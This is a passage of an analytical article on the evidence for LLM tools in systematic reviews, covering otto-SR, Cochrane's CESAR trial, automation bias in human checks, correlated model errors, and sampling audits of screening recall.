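Specificity is the share of ineligible records that a screener correctly rejects. At these rates, in a search of 5,000 records with 20 eligible studies, otto-SR would miss fewer than one eligible study on average, and the human reviewers would miss between three and four. Both would pass about 100 ineligible records, so the system's advantage in screening is almost entirely in recall.

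The human comparators in the first two phases were "graduate-level" researchers rather than the original review teams, who knew the subject and had written the criteria. Many ordinary review teams probably give screening to similar people, so the comparison is reasonable for those teams, but it is weaker evidence that otto-SR would beat an experienced Cochrane team.

In the fourth phase, otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. Some of the 50 additional studies may be newer than the original searches, because the system updated the reviews as well as repeating them. With the new data, two of the 12 reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. Statistical significance therefore changed in 25% of the reviews, but with so few reviews the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%.

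Two human reviewers had verified the data behind those final analyses by examining every discrepancy, so this phase tested an AI system together with human checkers. It shows that the combination can find evidence that published reviews lack, but not that the three results would have been right without the checking. Reviewing discrepancies also can't catch an error that otto-SR and the original authors both made.

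In a May 2026 conference abstract with the same title, Cao describes "superhuman performance" and reports that the system did about 12 work-years of reviewing in two days. The abstract doesn't mention the human verification, and the two days presumably don't include it.

### Cochrane's case for caution

In Nature's 2026 commentary *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Rupa Sarkar, called current tools "far from ready for mainstream adoption". Cochrane had been evaluating tools for screening and data extraction, and had found that the whole process took longer than doing the work by hand. Both the tools and their users needed a lot of training before the results were reliable.

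These delays don't necessarily contradict otto-SR's two days, because Cochrane counted the whole process, including training, while Cao's figure apparently counts only the automated run. Training should also take less time as teams gain experience. Sarkar gives no figures for the delays, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra time is temporary.

Sarkar's argument about independence will stay relevant for longer. Private companies developed most of the tools that Cochrane looked at, and few of the underlying models are open source. Reviews of drugs and medical devices need to be independent of industry, and Sarkar points out that nobody can examine whether a closed tool tends to include trials that favour one company's drug. High average accuracy wouldn't rule out this bias, because a tool that misses only 3% of trials could still miss mostly unfavourable ones.

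Sarkar also argues, correctly, that reviewing takes judgement about which questions are worth asking and what the results mean for patients. This is a weaker objection to automating screening and extraction, because people already follow written rules for those steps. Cochrane has an interest in the outcome, since its reputation depends on careful human reviews.

Early accuracy studies support caution about AI reviewers. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 comparisons of generative AI with human reviewers, found through a search in January 2025.

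| Task | Range of errors | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Searching: relevant studies missed | 68% to 96% | 91% |
| Screening: wrong exclusions | 1% to 83% | 28% |
| Screening: wrong inclusions | 0% to 29% | 10% |
| Data extraction: wrong items | 4% to 31% | 14% |
| Risk of bias: wrong judgements | 10% to 56% | 27% |

The models in these studies are several generations old, so the medians are weak evidence about current systems. Still, the extraction figure is almost the same as the 15% for people. The models did by far the worst at searching, although only three studies tested it. Cochrane's March 2026 guidance similarly accepts AI search agents for a first look at the literature, but not as part of the formal search.

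### What an accuracy figure can hide

Most of the studies that Clark and colleagues found measured AI against published human reviews. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, by researchers at Pfizer and the AI company Elicit, does the same with Cochrane reviews, treating their published decisions and data as correct. If 15% of a review's extracted items are wrong, a perfect tool will score 85% against it, while a tool that makes all the same mistakes and no others will score 100%.

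Missing studies can even reverse the ranking of two tools. Suppose 25 eligible studies exist, but the published review found only 20:

| | Found among the review's 20 | Found among the 5 it missed | Measured recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool X | 19 | 0 | 95% | 76% |
| Tool Y | 18 | 5 | 90% | 92% |

Tool Y is much better but has the lower recall score. Its precision score also drops because the test counts its five extra studies as false positives.

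The otto-SR team dealt with this problem for data extraction and risk of bias, but not for screening. In the first two phases, it built the reference standard by blinded adjudication, in which judges decide on the right answer without knowing who gave which one. For screening, it used the original reviews' decisions, so the human comparators' 81.7% measures how well they matched another human team. Some of their apparent misses may have been reasonable disagreements, or cases where the original team applied an unwritten rule.

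Accuracy figures also usually count every item equally. Suppose a tool extracts 20 items from each paper in the five-trial example, or 100 in total, and gets 99 right. If the one error is trial B's result, copied from the wrong week, the review reports a benefit that isn't there. A tool that got seven items wrong, all of them countries or publication years, would score 93% and still produce the correct estimate.

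Real errors aren't spread evenly either. Clark and colleagues found that AI did less well on outcomes than on easy items such as countries and publication years, which matches the extraction tests described earlier.

Published reviews are often online, so a model's training data may also include the test's answers. The model might then include a trial because it has memorized the review's reference list, and it would do worse on a new question. Memorization is a poor explanation for otto-SR's additional studies, because they weren't on the reference lists. It could have improved the results of the first three phases, which used existing reviews. The cleanest solution is to test a model on reviews that were unpublished when its training data ended.

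Finally, a test can define agreement so loosely that an estimate passes even when it changes the review's conclusion, as in the *AutoSynthesis* comparison. In the five-trial example, its tolerance of 0.20 standard deviations would be 2 points either way, so any estimate from -1 to 3 would count as agreeing with the correct estimate of 1.0. Six of the seven extraction errors worked through earlier would pass this test, and five of those six lead the review to report a false benefit. The otto-SR paper reports changes in statistical significance, which is more informative, though a result close to the significance threshold can cross it when the estimate has barely changed.

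### Safeguards that the studies rarely report

*Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, June 2026) examined 229 studies that had tested LLMs on review tasks. The studies, found in a search that ended in December 2025, contained 440 separate tests. Cao is a co-author, so the criticism comes partly from someone who builds these systems.

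The clearest gap was that in all but one of the tests (99.8%), the study didn't report locking the test set, which means setting it aside until the prompt is final. Locking is the usual protection against inflated scores. Developers usually try several prompts and keep the best one. If they choose it by its score on the test data, the final score will be too high, because they have fitted the prompt to those particular papers.

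Some teams may have locked their test sets without reporting it, so this doesn't show that almost every result is inflated, but readers can't tell which results to discount. Clark and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in their smaller sample, where many evaluators already knew the right answers or adjusted their prompts during the evaluation to get the best performance.

Lai and colleagues also scored the studies from 0 to 1 on how fully they reported their methods. The average was 0.52, but it fell to 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about a protocol. Without a protocol, readers can't know whether the researchers ran several tests and published only the best one, the same problem trial registration was meant to solve. Even so, Lai and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be low in 60.6% of their assessments.

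The researchers' own claims were mostly careful. They claimed that the LLM had outperformed something else in nearly two-thirds of the tests, and that it was ready for practical use in almost half. They qualified 93.3% of the claims about practical use. Such qualifications are easily lost when someone repeats the result, as the otto-SR conference abstract shows.

### CESAR

Reviewers want better evidence of how well automation tools perform. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 89% of respondents had used an automation tool, but many had later abandoned one. The main barrier was not knowing how well a given tool performed. Cochrane's CESAR study is an attempt to measure this under working conditions.

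Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) based the design of *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* on adaptive platform trials, which compared many COVID-19 treatments with one shared control group and dropped those that didn't work. CESAR compares AI tools with a shared control, a conventional human team. Researchers can add or remove tools without restarting the study, which is useful because a model may be out of date before a normal study of it is published.

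Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. otto-SR was among the nine on the shortlist. Author teams will use the two chosen tools while updating 10 to 15 Cochrane reviews. The study compares human work with semi-automated and fully automated versions of abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. The researchers also repeat each fully automated task ten times in one day to see how much the results vary.

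CESAR avoids several of the problems described above. Because the reviews are being updated during the study, the new decisions cannot be in any model's training data. CESAR measures time until someone has verified the output, so the time savings will account for checking. It also classifies errors by their consequences. A major error could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected, a moderate error could not, and an inconsequential difference probably wouldn't affect how anyone interpreted the data. CESAR then traces how the errors affect the meta-analyses and the certainty ratings.

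In slides under the same title from April 2026, Gartlehner gave the rules for dropping a tool. Crossing either limit is enough:

| Measure | Drop the tool if the estimate is | Or if the upper confidence limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in screening | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Specificity in full-text screening | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Sensitivity in data extraction | Below 90% | Below 98% |

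The researchers would keep a tool that found 45 of 50 eligible studies, because the upper confidence limit for its sensitivity would be just above 95%. They would drop one that found 180 of 200, which is also 90%, because the larger sample makes it very unlikely that the tool's true sensitivity reaches 95%. They will also drop a tool if more than 3% of its extractions contain major errors.

The screening limits are based on a survey of users' expectations rather than on human performance. otto-SR's human comparators, at 81.7%, would barely have passed the first limit and would have failed the second unless the sample was tiny. CESAR could therefore drop a tool that performs better than the people it would replace, though its human control group should at least show if this happens.

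The study is also limited because its sample is small, Cochrane teams are more experienced than most, and searching isn't among the tasks. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his employers, has owned a stake in Nested Knowledge since 2024, though he has no personal interest in it. Knowledgespeak, a trade news service, reported that the team aimed to finish in the second half of 2026 and then write up the results. No results had appeared by early December.

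### More reviews with fewer errors each

Even if AI makes fewer errors than people, the number of flawed reviews could rise. Suppose human teams publish 100 reviews and 20% reach a wrong conclusion, so 20 are flawed. If AI cuts the rate to 7% but makes reviews so easy to produce that 1,000 are published, 70 are flawed. At these rates, the number of flawed reviews rises if the total number of reviews grows more than about 2.9-fold (20/7).

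The error rates are the weakest part of this argument. They are close to the shares of wrong items in otto-SR's extraction test, 20.3% for people and 6.9% for the system, but a wrong item doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion. If a meta-analysis used 40 items and errors struck them independently, about 95% of reviews would contain at least one error even at the 7% rate (1 − 0.93⁴⁰), but most of those errors would change nothing important. To support the argument, we would need to know the share of finished reviews that reach a wrong conclusion, and nobody has measured this for AI and human reviews side by side. *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews* (Jay, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan to study how well teams conduct AI-assisted reviews. That study would help, although a well-conducted review can still be wrong.

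A rise in the number of reviews is easier to believe, because a complete AI review can cost about $20. Cochrane has warned of "a surge in unreliable, biased and low-quality reviews". *Systematic reviews are publishing us out of a job* (Schofield, 2026), a November opinion piece, argues that there is already a glut and that returns diminish quickly when reviews arrive faster than new data. These warnings don't measure the increase, and a tenfold rise is only an assumption.

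Whether more reviews do more harm depends largely on what they are about. Suppose there are 1,000 questions that doctors need answered:

| | 100 human reviews | 1,000 AI reviews on different questions | 1,000 AI reviews on the same 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reviews | 80 | 930 | 930 |
| Flawed reviews | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Questions with no review | 900 | 0 | 900 |

If the new reviews answer new questions, the 50 extra flawed reviews have to be weighed against 900 questions that no longer lack a review. Let h be the average harm from a flawed review and u the average harm from having no review, both compared with having a sound one:

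- harm with human reviews = 20h + 900u
- harm with AI reviews = 70h
- the two are equal when u = 50h/900 = h/18

On these figures, automation does more harm only if a flawed review is over 18 times as harmful as no review. That is possible for some questions, because a flawed review can persuade a whole health system to pay for something useless, while a doctor who knows that nobody has reviewed the evidence may be cautious. But doctors still have to treat patients without a review, and they may rely on habit or on whichever trial they happened to read.

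An outdated review can do similar harm. Three of the 12 Cochrane reviews that otto-SR updated changed in statistical significance after people verified the new data, which gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Some of those changes may have come from correcting old mistakes rather than adding new trials. Either way, readers of the original reviews would have relied on a result that the fuller evidence didn't support.

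The argument is stronger if the 1,000 reviews cover the same 100 questions ten times each. If their errors are independent, most reviews of each question will usually be right, but each question has a 52% chance of getting at least one flawed review (1 − 0.93¹⁰). A company or campaign looking for a convenient answer would have more reviews to choose from. If the reviews all use the same model and fail on the same questions, the 70 flawed reviews could fall on seven questions. Fewer questions would then have a wrong answer than with the human reviews, but all ten reviews of each of those seven questions would agree on the wrong answer.

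In her commentary, Sarkar proposes using AI to help build one central dataset of malaria trials, which people would verify, rather than to produce more individual reviews. A team reviewing malaria treatments for children and another reviewing them for adults now screen and extract many of the same studies separately. If both used the central dataset, they would duplicate less work and could check each number more closely. A misread trial would affect every review that used the dataset, but a single correction could also reach all of them.

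## Whether a second check catches the error

Sarkar's central dataset would depend on people verifying its entries. Most plans for AI-assisted reviews, including the joint policy of Cochrane and its partners, also rely on human oversight. The argument is that a person will compare the LLM's output with the papers and correct the mistakes. This works if the checker:

- opens the source, instead of judging whether the answer looks reasonable
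- reaches an independent judgement
- has enough time
- can notice what the LLM has left out

### A human check of an LLM's draft

The best direct test, *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), took place within six ongoing systematic reviews. It compared two ways of extracting 9,341 data items from 63 studies. In one, people did all the work. In the other, an LLM (Claude 2.1, 3.0 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet, all long superseded) drafted the table and a person verified it. Adjudicators then classified the errors without knowing which method had produced them. The breakdown by error type comes from Gartlehner's March 2025 slides, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*.

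| | LLM draft checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Misallocated data | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Incorrect calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The AI-assisted method was usually faster, though it took longer in one of the six reviews. It was also slightly more accurate overall, but it made about as many major errors, which could lead to a wrong conclusion, as the other method. At a rate of 2.5%, about 230 major errors, or between three and four per study, remained after a person had checked the draft. Omissions were the most common error with both methods.

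The true error rates are probably higher than the study measured, because the adjudicators opened the papers only when the two tables disagreed. The tables agreed on 77.2% of the items, about 7,200, and any wrong value that appeared in both counted as correct. If 3% of the agreed items were wrong, each method's error rate would be 2.3 percentage points higher, but the comparison between the methods would hardly change.

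*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (June 2026) is the protocol for a similar study of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 trials in children. No results are available yet. Like the earlier study, this one will miss errors that both methods share, because the adjudicator will not check items on which they agree. The researchers will also give the model some of its extractions, including known errors, and ask it to find the mistakes. If it misses any, they will point out which items to correct and have it try again.

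### Testing the four assumptions

About 75 fabricated items remained in the AI-assisted tables after the human check. Some checkers may not have looked up every number, since opening the paper should reveal that an invented value isn't there.

Having the source open isn't enough either. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The relevant table was on the same screen as each figure. The researchers had planted errors like those that LLMs make:

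| Planted error | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| A misspelled number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or emissions category | 77% |
| A number that broke the definitions given on the screen | 31% |

The last kind resembles the hardest extraction errors in a systematic review, such as a per-protocol result entered as intention-to-treat. But everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion, so the results can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made without one.

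Other experiments test whether people judge independently of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradicting information. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested for this bias in abstract screening with 977 students, graduates and professionals. Participants saw AI recommendations to include abstracts, AI disapprovals or no AI opinion. Seeing the AI's opinion consistently biased participants' decisions.

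Experts can also be misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

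The effect can be much smaller. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work, as reviewers do when they check their own review. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, and received AI advice. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. Of those switches, 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one and 29 did the reverse. The 38 harmful switches were 7% of all assessments, but that total includes assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher.

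Time pressure didn't change that 7%, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Checkers have little time for each item in data extraction. The studies in Gartlehner and colleagues' comparison averaged 148 items each, so 84 minutes is roughly 34 seconds per item for the whole AI-assisted process. Beck and colleagues found that people flagged fewer errors when they had to type the correct value, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

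For screening, a full check would take almost as long as doing the work by hand. Huotala and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people take about 89 seconds to screen a paper. At that speed, screening the 5,772 records in an average review would take 143 hours. A team that wants to save time will therefore check mainly the records that the LLM included or marked as uncertain, and nobody will read the trials it wrongly excluded.

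Omissions are hard to notice even when the evidence is in view. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten experienced breast-screening readers examine 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also rejected more of the AI's false alarms in the second round, so part of the drop may have come from a general reluctance to call cases suspicious. Still, the result is worrying for data extraction, because when an LLM writes "not reported", the checker has no number to look up.

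### Why two checkers can miss the same errors

Suppose an LLM's tables contain 100 errors. Seventy are easy to spot, and each checker misses 10% of them. The other 30 are hard, and each checker misses 80%. One checker will miss 31 errors in total. If misses were independent, two checkers would both miss 31% of 31%, or 9.6 errors. In fact they would both miss 19.9:

| Checkers | Easy errors missed by all | Hard errors missed by all | Total | Total if misses were independent |
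|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 24 | 31 | 31 |
| Two | 0.7 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 9.6 |
| Three | 0.07 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 3.0 |

The checkers in this example miss the same errors because those errors are hard for both of them, not because one checker influences the other. After the second check, almost all the remaining errors are hard, so a third check of the same kind finds few of them.

Some screening errors stem from the papers or the review's criteria, and any screener could make them. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) examined disagreements between LLMs and people in six software engineering reviews. Recurring causes included ambiguous terms and details missing from abstracts. LLMs also gave too much weight to keywords, a mistake that a second LLM might repeat but a person might not.

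Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that each misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

- share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, each checker misses 31% of errors and ρ is 0.48, so 19.9% of errors get past both. Halving the correlation would reduce this to 14.7%. Keeping the correlation but lowering each checker's miss rate to 20% would reduce it to 11.7%. Making the checkers more accurate can therefore help more than making their errors less correlated.

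### How far LLMs share errors

Three studies give evidence on how often LLMs' errors coincide. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two large leaderboards. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the same items. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro separately extract 384 data fields from eight knee surgery studies.

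| Test | Shared errors | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | Same wrong answer 60% of the time when two models were both wrong | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models | Same wrong answer 42% of the time when two models were both wrong | 13% |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | All nine models wrong on 51 items (5.1%) | Fewer than 1 item |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | Both models wrong on 15 fields | 1.4 fields (calculated below) |

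The knee surgery test is small, but it is the closest to a real systematic review. Vivekanantha and colleagues don't compare their result with chance, but GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 of the 384 fields and Gemini on 21. If their errors were independent, both models would have been wrong on about 1.4 fields (25 × 21/384), but both were wrong on 15. The two wrong answers may have differed in some of those 15 fields, in which case comparing them would have revealed a problem. In another 28 fields, both models gave only part of the answer.

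Using models from different developers helps a little. On the larger of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards, models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about seven percentage points more often, after adjusting for other similarities, and on the smaller one the difference was about two points. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies, so a second accurate model makes fewer mistakes but is more likely to repeat those the first one makes.

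Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports slightly more encouraging results, with groups of models chosen for diversity giving fewer wrong answers by majority vote on all ten benchmarks. The gains were small, though. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100.

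A majority vote among models can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and could outvote those that were right.

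High agreement is also common in screening. Huotala and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.83 between LLMs, on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the models missed about half of the relevant papers. Much of this agreement probably comes from the many records that are easy to exclude. A team could mistake the high agreement for evidence that the models kept the relevant papers. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) screened abstracts with a DeepSeek model and a Mistral model, neither of which was given the other's answers. It warns that the two models' answers should not count as statistically independent evidence that a decision is correct.

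Models can also make the same error because the pipeline gives them the same incomplete text. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) studied four models that searched company filings for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Fixed rules selected the passages that the models read, typically about 12% of a document. Gun then had other LLMs read a sample of the filings in full.

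When all four models reported a limit, the full reading confirmed it in 138 of 140 sampled filings. When all four reported none, about 5% of the filings contained one. Gun traced all 16 misses in the main sample to rules the models shared, such as which passages they read and which clauses the prompt asked for. A person who checked only the filings where the models disagreed would have found none of these misses. LLMs also did the full readings, so both they and the four models may have missed other limits.

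A review pipeline can create the same problem by leaving out supplementary files or cutting abstracts short. Four models may then agree that a trial didn't report an outcome when the result is in an appendix that none of them received.

### When ten reviews count as one

Shared errors can also make separate reviews appear to confirm each other. Suppose ten teams use the same pipeline on the five-trial example, and it always copies trial B's benefit at four weeks instead of 12. All ten reviews will report a pooled estimate of 1.73 (0.55 to 2.91) and a clear benefit. If each team independently had a 30% chance of making this mistake, all ten would make it about six times in a million. A guideline panel that assumed independence would find the agreement very convincing, even though all ten reviews rely on the same reading of trial B.

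*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* calculates how many independent votes a group of models is worth. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

- effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The nine models had a correlation of 0.39, so their votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

Nobody has measured this correlation for finished reviews. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If reviews behaved similarly, ten AI reviews would be worth about 1.3 independent ones, and ten human reviews with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 3.6. These figures are only illustrative because forecasting is a different task. The 0.77 comes from three different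 models, and errors would probably be more correlated across ten reviews that all used the same model.

Human reviews share errors too. For example, 19 meta-analyses used an inflated value from one mislabelled trial. But human teams often disagree, and a disagreement gives someone a reason to check the papers again.

### Which checks add information

A second check is useful only if it could give a different answer when the first one is wrong. Rerunning the same model on the same text is the weakest option because a model can repeat a mistake every time, as the high-confidence errors in the multi-agent extraction test showed.

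Blind re-extraction is better than checking the LLM's entries. A second person or model fills in an empty table without seeing the first one, and someone then settles the differences. Suppose the LLM has entered trial B's four-week benefit of 3 points instead of its 12-week benefit of 1 point. A person verifying that entry can find a 3 in the paper and approve it, while a person starting from an empty cell has to look for the 12-week result and will probably write 1. Comparing the tables also reveals omissions, because one table has a blank where the other has a number.

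Gartlehner's slides cite earlier research on human extraction, in which error rates were 34% to 36% with one person, 16% to 24% when a second person verified the first one's work, and 14% to 16% when two people worked independently. Verification therefore achieved most of the improvement that independent extraction did. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a direct comparison of the two methods on 30 trials. Independent extraction produced significantly fewer errors than verification but took 49 minutes longer on average, and the pooled estimates in six meta-analyses barely differed. A team with limited time could reserve independent extraction for the numbers that enter the meta-analysis and verify the rest.

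People can also extract the data before they see any AI output. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two reviewers extracted the data independently before comparing their work with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This saves less time than checking an LLM's draft, but the AI cannot influence the reviewers' initial extraction.

Adding a model from a different family is a cheap extra check. In the knee surgery test, running both GPT-5.2 and Gemini cost $3.22. Gemini was at least partly right on ten of the 25 fields that GPT-5.2 got wrong, so comparing their answers would have exposed at least ten errors. The other 15 errors could have gone undetected, so agreement between the models is a poor reason to skip the human check.

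Only a different source document can reveal an error in the paper itself. If trial A's paper labels its standard error of 1.41 as a standard deviation, careful people and models may all enter 1.41 as the standard deviation, however many check it. A registry record that gives the standard deviation as 10 would expose the mistake. The registry is less help with trial G, because whoever invented its patients could post the same invented results there. A checker would need that trial's patient-level data.

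## Audits that could catch errors before publication

An audit can estimate how many errors remain in an AI system's output after a team has corrected every mistake it can find. Someone checks part of the work against the sources and uses the result to estimate an upper limit on the number of errors that could remain in the rest. Each stage of a review needs its own audit.

### Testing the search

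The simplest test of a search uses studies the team already knows are eligible, perhaps from an earlier review or from experts. The team keeps the list from whoever writes the search, then counts how many of the studies the search finds. This exposes a badly worded query or a database with large gaps, and it takes little time once the list exists.

If a search finds all 20 known studies, this shows with 95% confidence only that its recall is above 86%. A search with true recall r has an r²⁰ chance of finding all 20, which is about 5% when r is 0.86. To show recall above 95%, the search would have to find all of 59 known studies. If it found 19 of 20, the lower 95% confidence limit on recall would be 78%.

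The calculation also assumes that the known studies are typical. They are probably easier to find than average, since well-known studies tend to be in the main databases. If the list contains no studies of a certain type, such as trials published only in Chinese, the test can't detect that a search misses them all.

Two independent searches can give an estimate without any list. This method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. If one search finds n₁ eligible studies, another finds n₂, and m studies turn up in both:

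- estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one search finds 18 studies, the other finds 16, and 14 are in both. Together they find 20 different studies. The estimated total is 18 × 16 / 14, or 20.6, so about one study seems to be missing.

The estimate is too low if the searches tend to miss the same studies. Suppose five more eligible studies exist in a database that neither search covers. The three counts don't change, so the estimate is still 20.6, but the true total is 25 and the combined recall is 80%. Two LLM agents that both search PubMed would have this problem. A librarian's database query and a search through citations would make a better pair. Capture-recapture requires a second search and screening of any extra records. None of the audits of AI-screened reviews described below used it, so it is still only a proposal for such reviews.

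### Sampling the excluded records

To audit the records an LLM excluded, a person screens a random sample of them without seeing the LLM's reasons and counts how many were eligible.

Suppose the LLM excluded 5,000 records, and a person reads 300 of them and finds none eligible. If M eligible records were in the pile, each had a 94% chance of staying out of the sample:

- chance of finding none ≈ 0.94^M

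This chance drops below 5% when M reaches 49, so up to 48 eligible records could remain. The rule of three, a common shortcut, gives a similar limit of 50 records, based on a highest plausible error rate of 3/300, or 1%. If the review included 20 studies and missed 48, its recall could be as low as 29% (20/68). A clean sample makes it likely that the true number of missed records is much lower, but the team still can't claim high recall after spending 7.4 hours reading the sample at 89 seconds per record.

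To show 95% recall with 20 included studies, the team can afford to have missed one study (20/21 is 95.2%) but not two (20/22 is 90.9%). It therefore needs a sample so large that two eligible records would both escape it no more than 5% of the time. If the team reads a share f of the pile:

- (1 − f)² = 0.05
- f = 1 − √0.05 = 0.78

The team has to read 78% of the excluded records, about 3,880, and find none eligible. That would take 96 hours, compared with 124 hours for all of them. A review with more included studies needs a smaller sample, because it can miss more studies and still reach the target recall. The table gives the share of excluded records that a team must read, finding none eligible, to show a given recall with 95% confidence.

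| Studies included | To show 80% recall | To show 90% recall | To show 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% | 63% | 78% |
| 100 | 11% | 22% | 39% |
| 500 | 2% | 5% | 11% |

A review with five eligible studies, like the invented example, must include all five to reach 95% recall, because missing one lowers recall to 80%. To have a 95% chance of catching a single missed study, its team would have to read a random 95% of the excluded records.

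These figures assume that the auditor recognises every eligible record. According to Flemyng and colleagues, a person screening abstracts alone has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. At that rate, the upper limit in the first calculation rises from 48 to about 55. Sampling the exclusions also can't reveal a study that the search never retrieved.

### Ranked sampling and stopping rules

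Reviewers can find missed studies with less work by first checking the exclusions most likely to be wrong. The LLM gives each exclusion a confidence score, and a person reads those with the lowest scores or samples them more heavily.

Reading the most doubtful exclusions first is a good way to find errors but a poor way to measure how many are left. Suppose a person reads the 1,000 most doubtful of the 5,000 exclusions and finds no errors. Proving 95% recall without trusting the scores would still mean reading 78% of the other 4,000, for a total of about 4,100 records, which is more than a purely random sample would require. Ranking reduces the work of proving recall only if the team assumes something about how good the ranking is.

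Stopping rules, which help people using ranking tools decide when to stop reading, depend on such assumptions. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) set out what a sound rule needs in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*. The user must be able to choose a recall target, the rule must give a reliable level of confidence that the screening has reached it, and the rule can't depend on a setting that nobody could choose well without knowing the results in advance.

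The common rule of stopping after a fixed number of exclusions in a row fails all of these tests. Callaghan and colleagues cite an evaluation of stopping after 50 consecutive exclusions. In the worst 5% of runs, recall was 53% or lower, and the most common amount of work saved was zero. *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 stopping methods in simulations on 81 datasets from finished reviews and similar projects. Stopping after a fixed run of exclusions gave an average recall of 34%. Rankings often have long stretches without a relevant record before a new cluster appears, and the rule stops screening during such a stretch.

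Only one of the 15 methods, CMH, never stopped before reaching its recall target. CMH treats the latest stretch of the list as if it were a random sample of the records that remained, then does much the same calculation as in the previous section. This is cautious as long as the ranking is at least as good as chance, because a good ranking would have moved any missed record up the list. Because of this caution, people using a 95% target would have read, on average, another 34% of the remaining records after reaching it. CMH is named after two researchers, one of whom, Müller-Hansen, also co-authored the comparison.

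CMH saves little work in a small review. With 20 eligible records and a 95% target, a person who had found all 20 would still have to read 78% of the remaining list before stopping. The datasets in the comparison had 167 relevant records on average, for which the same calculation gives about 28%.

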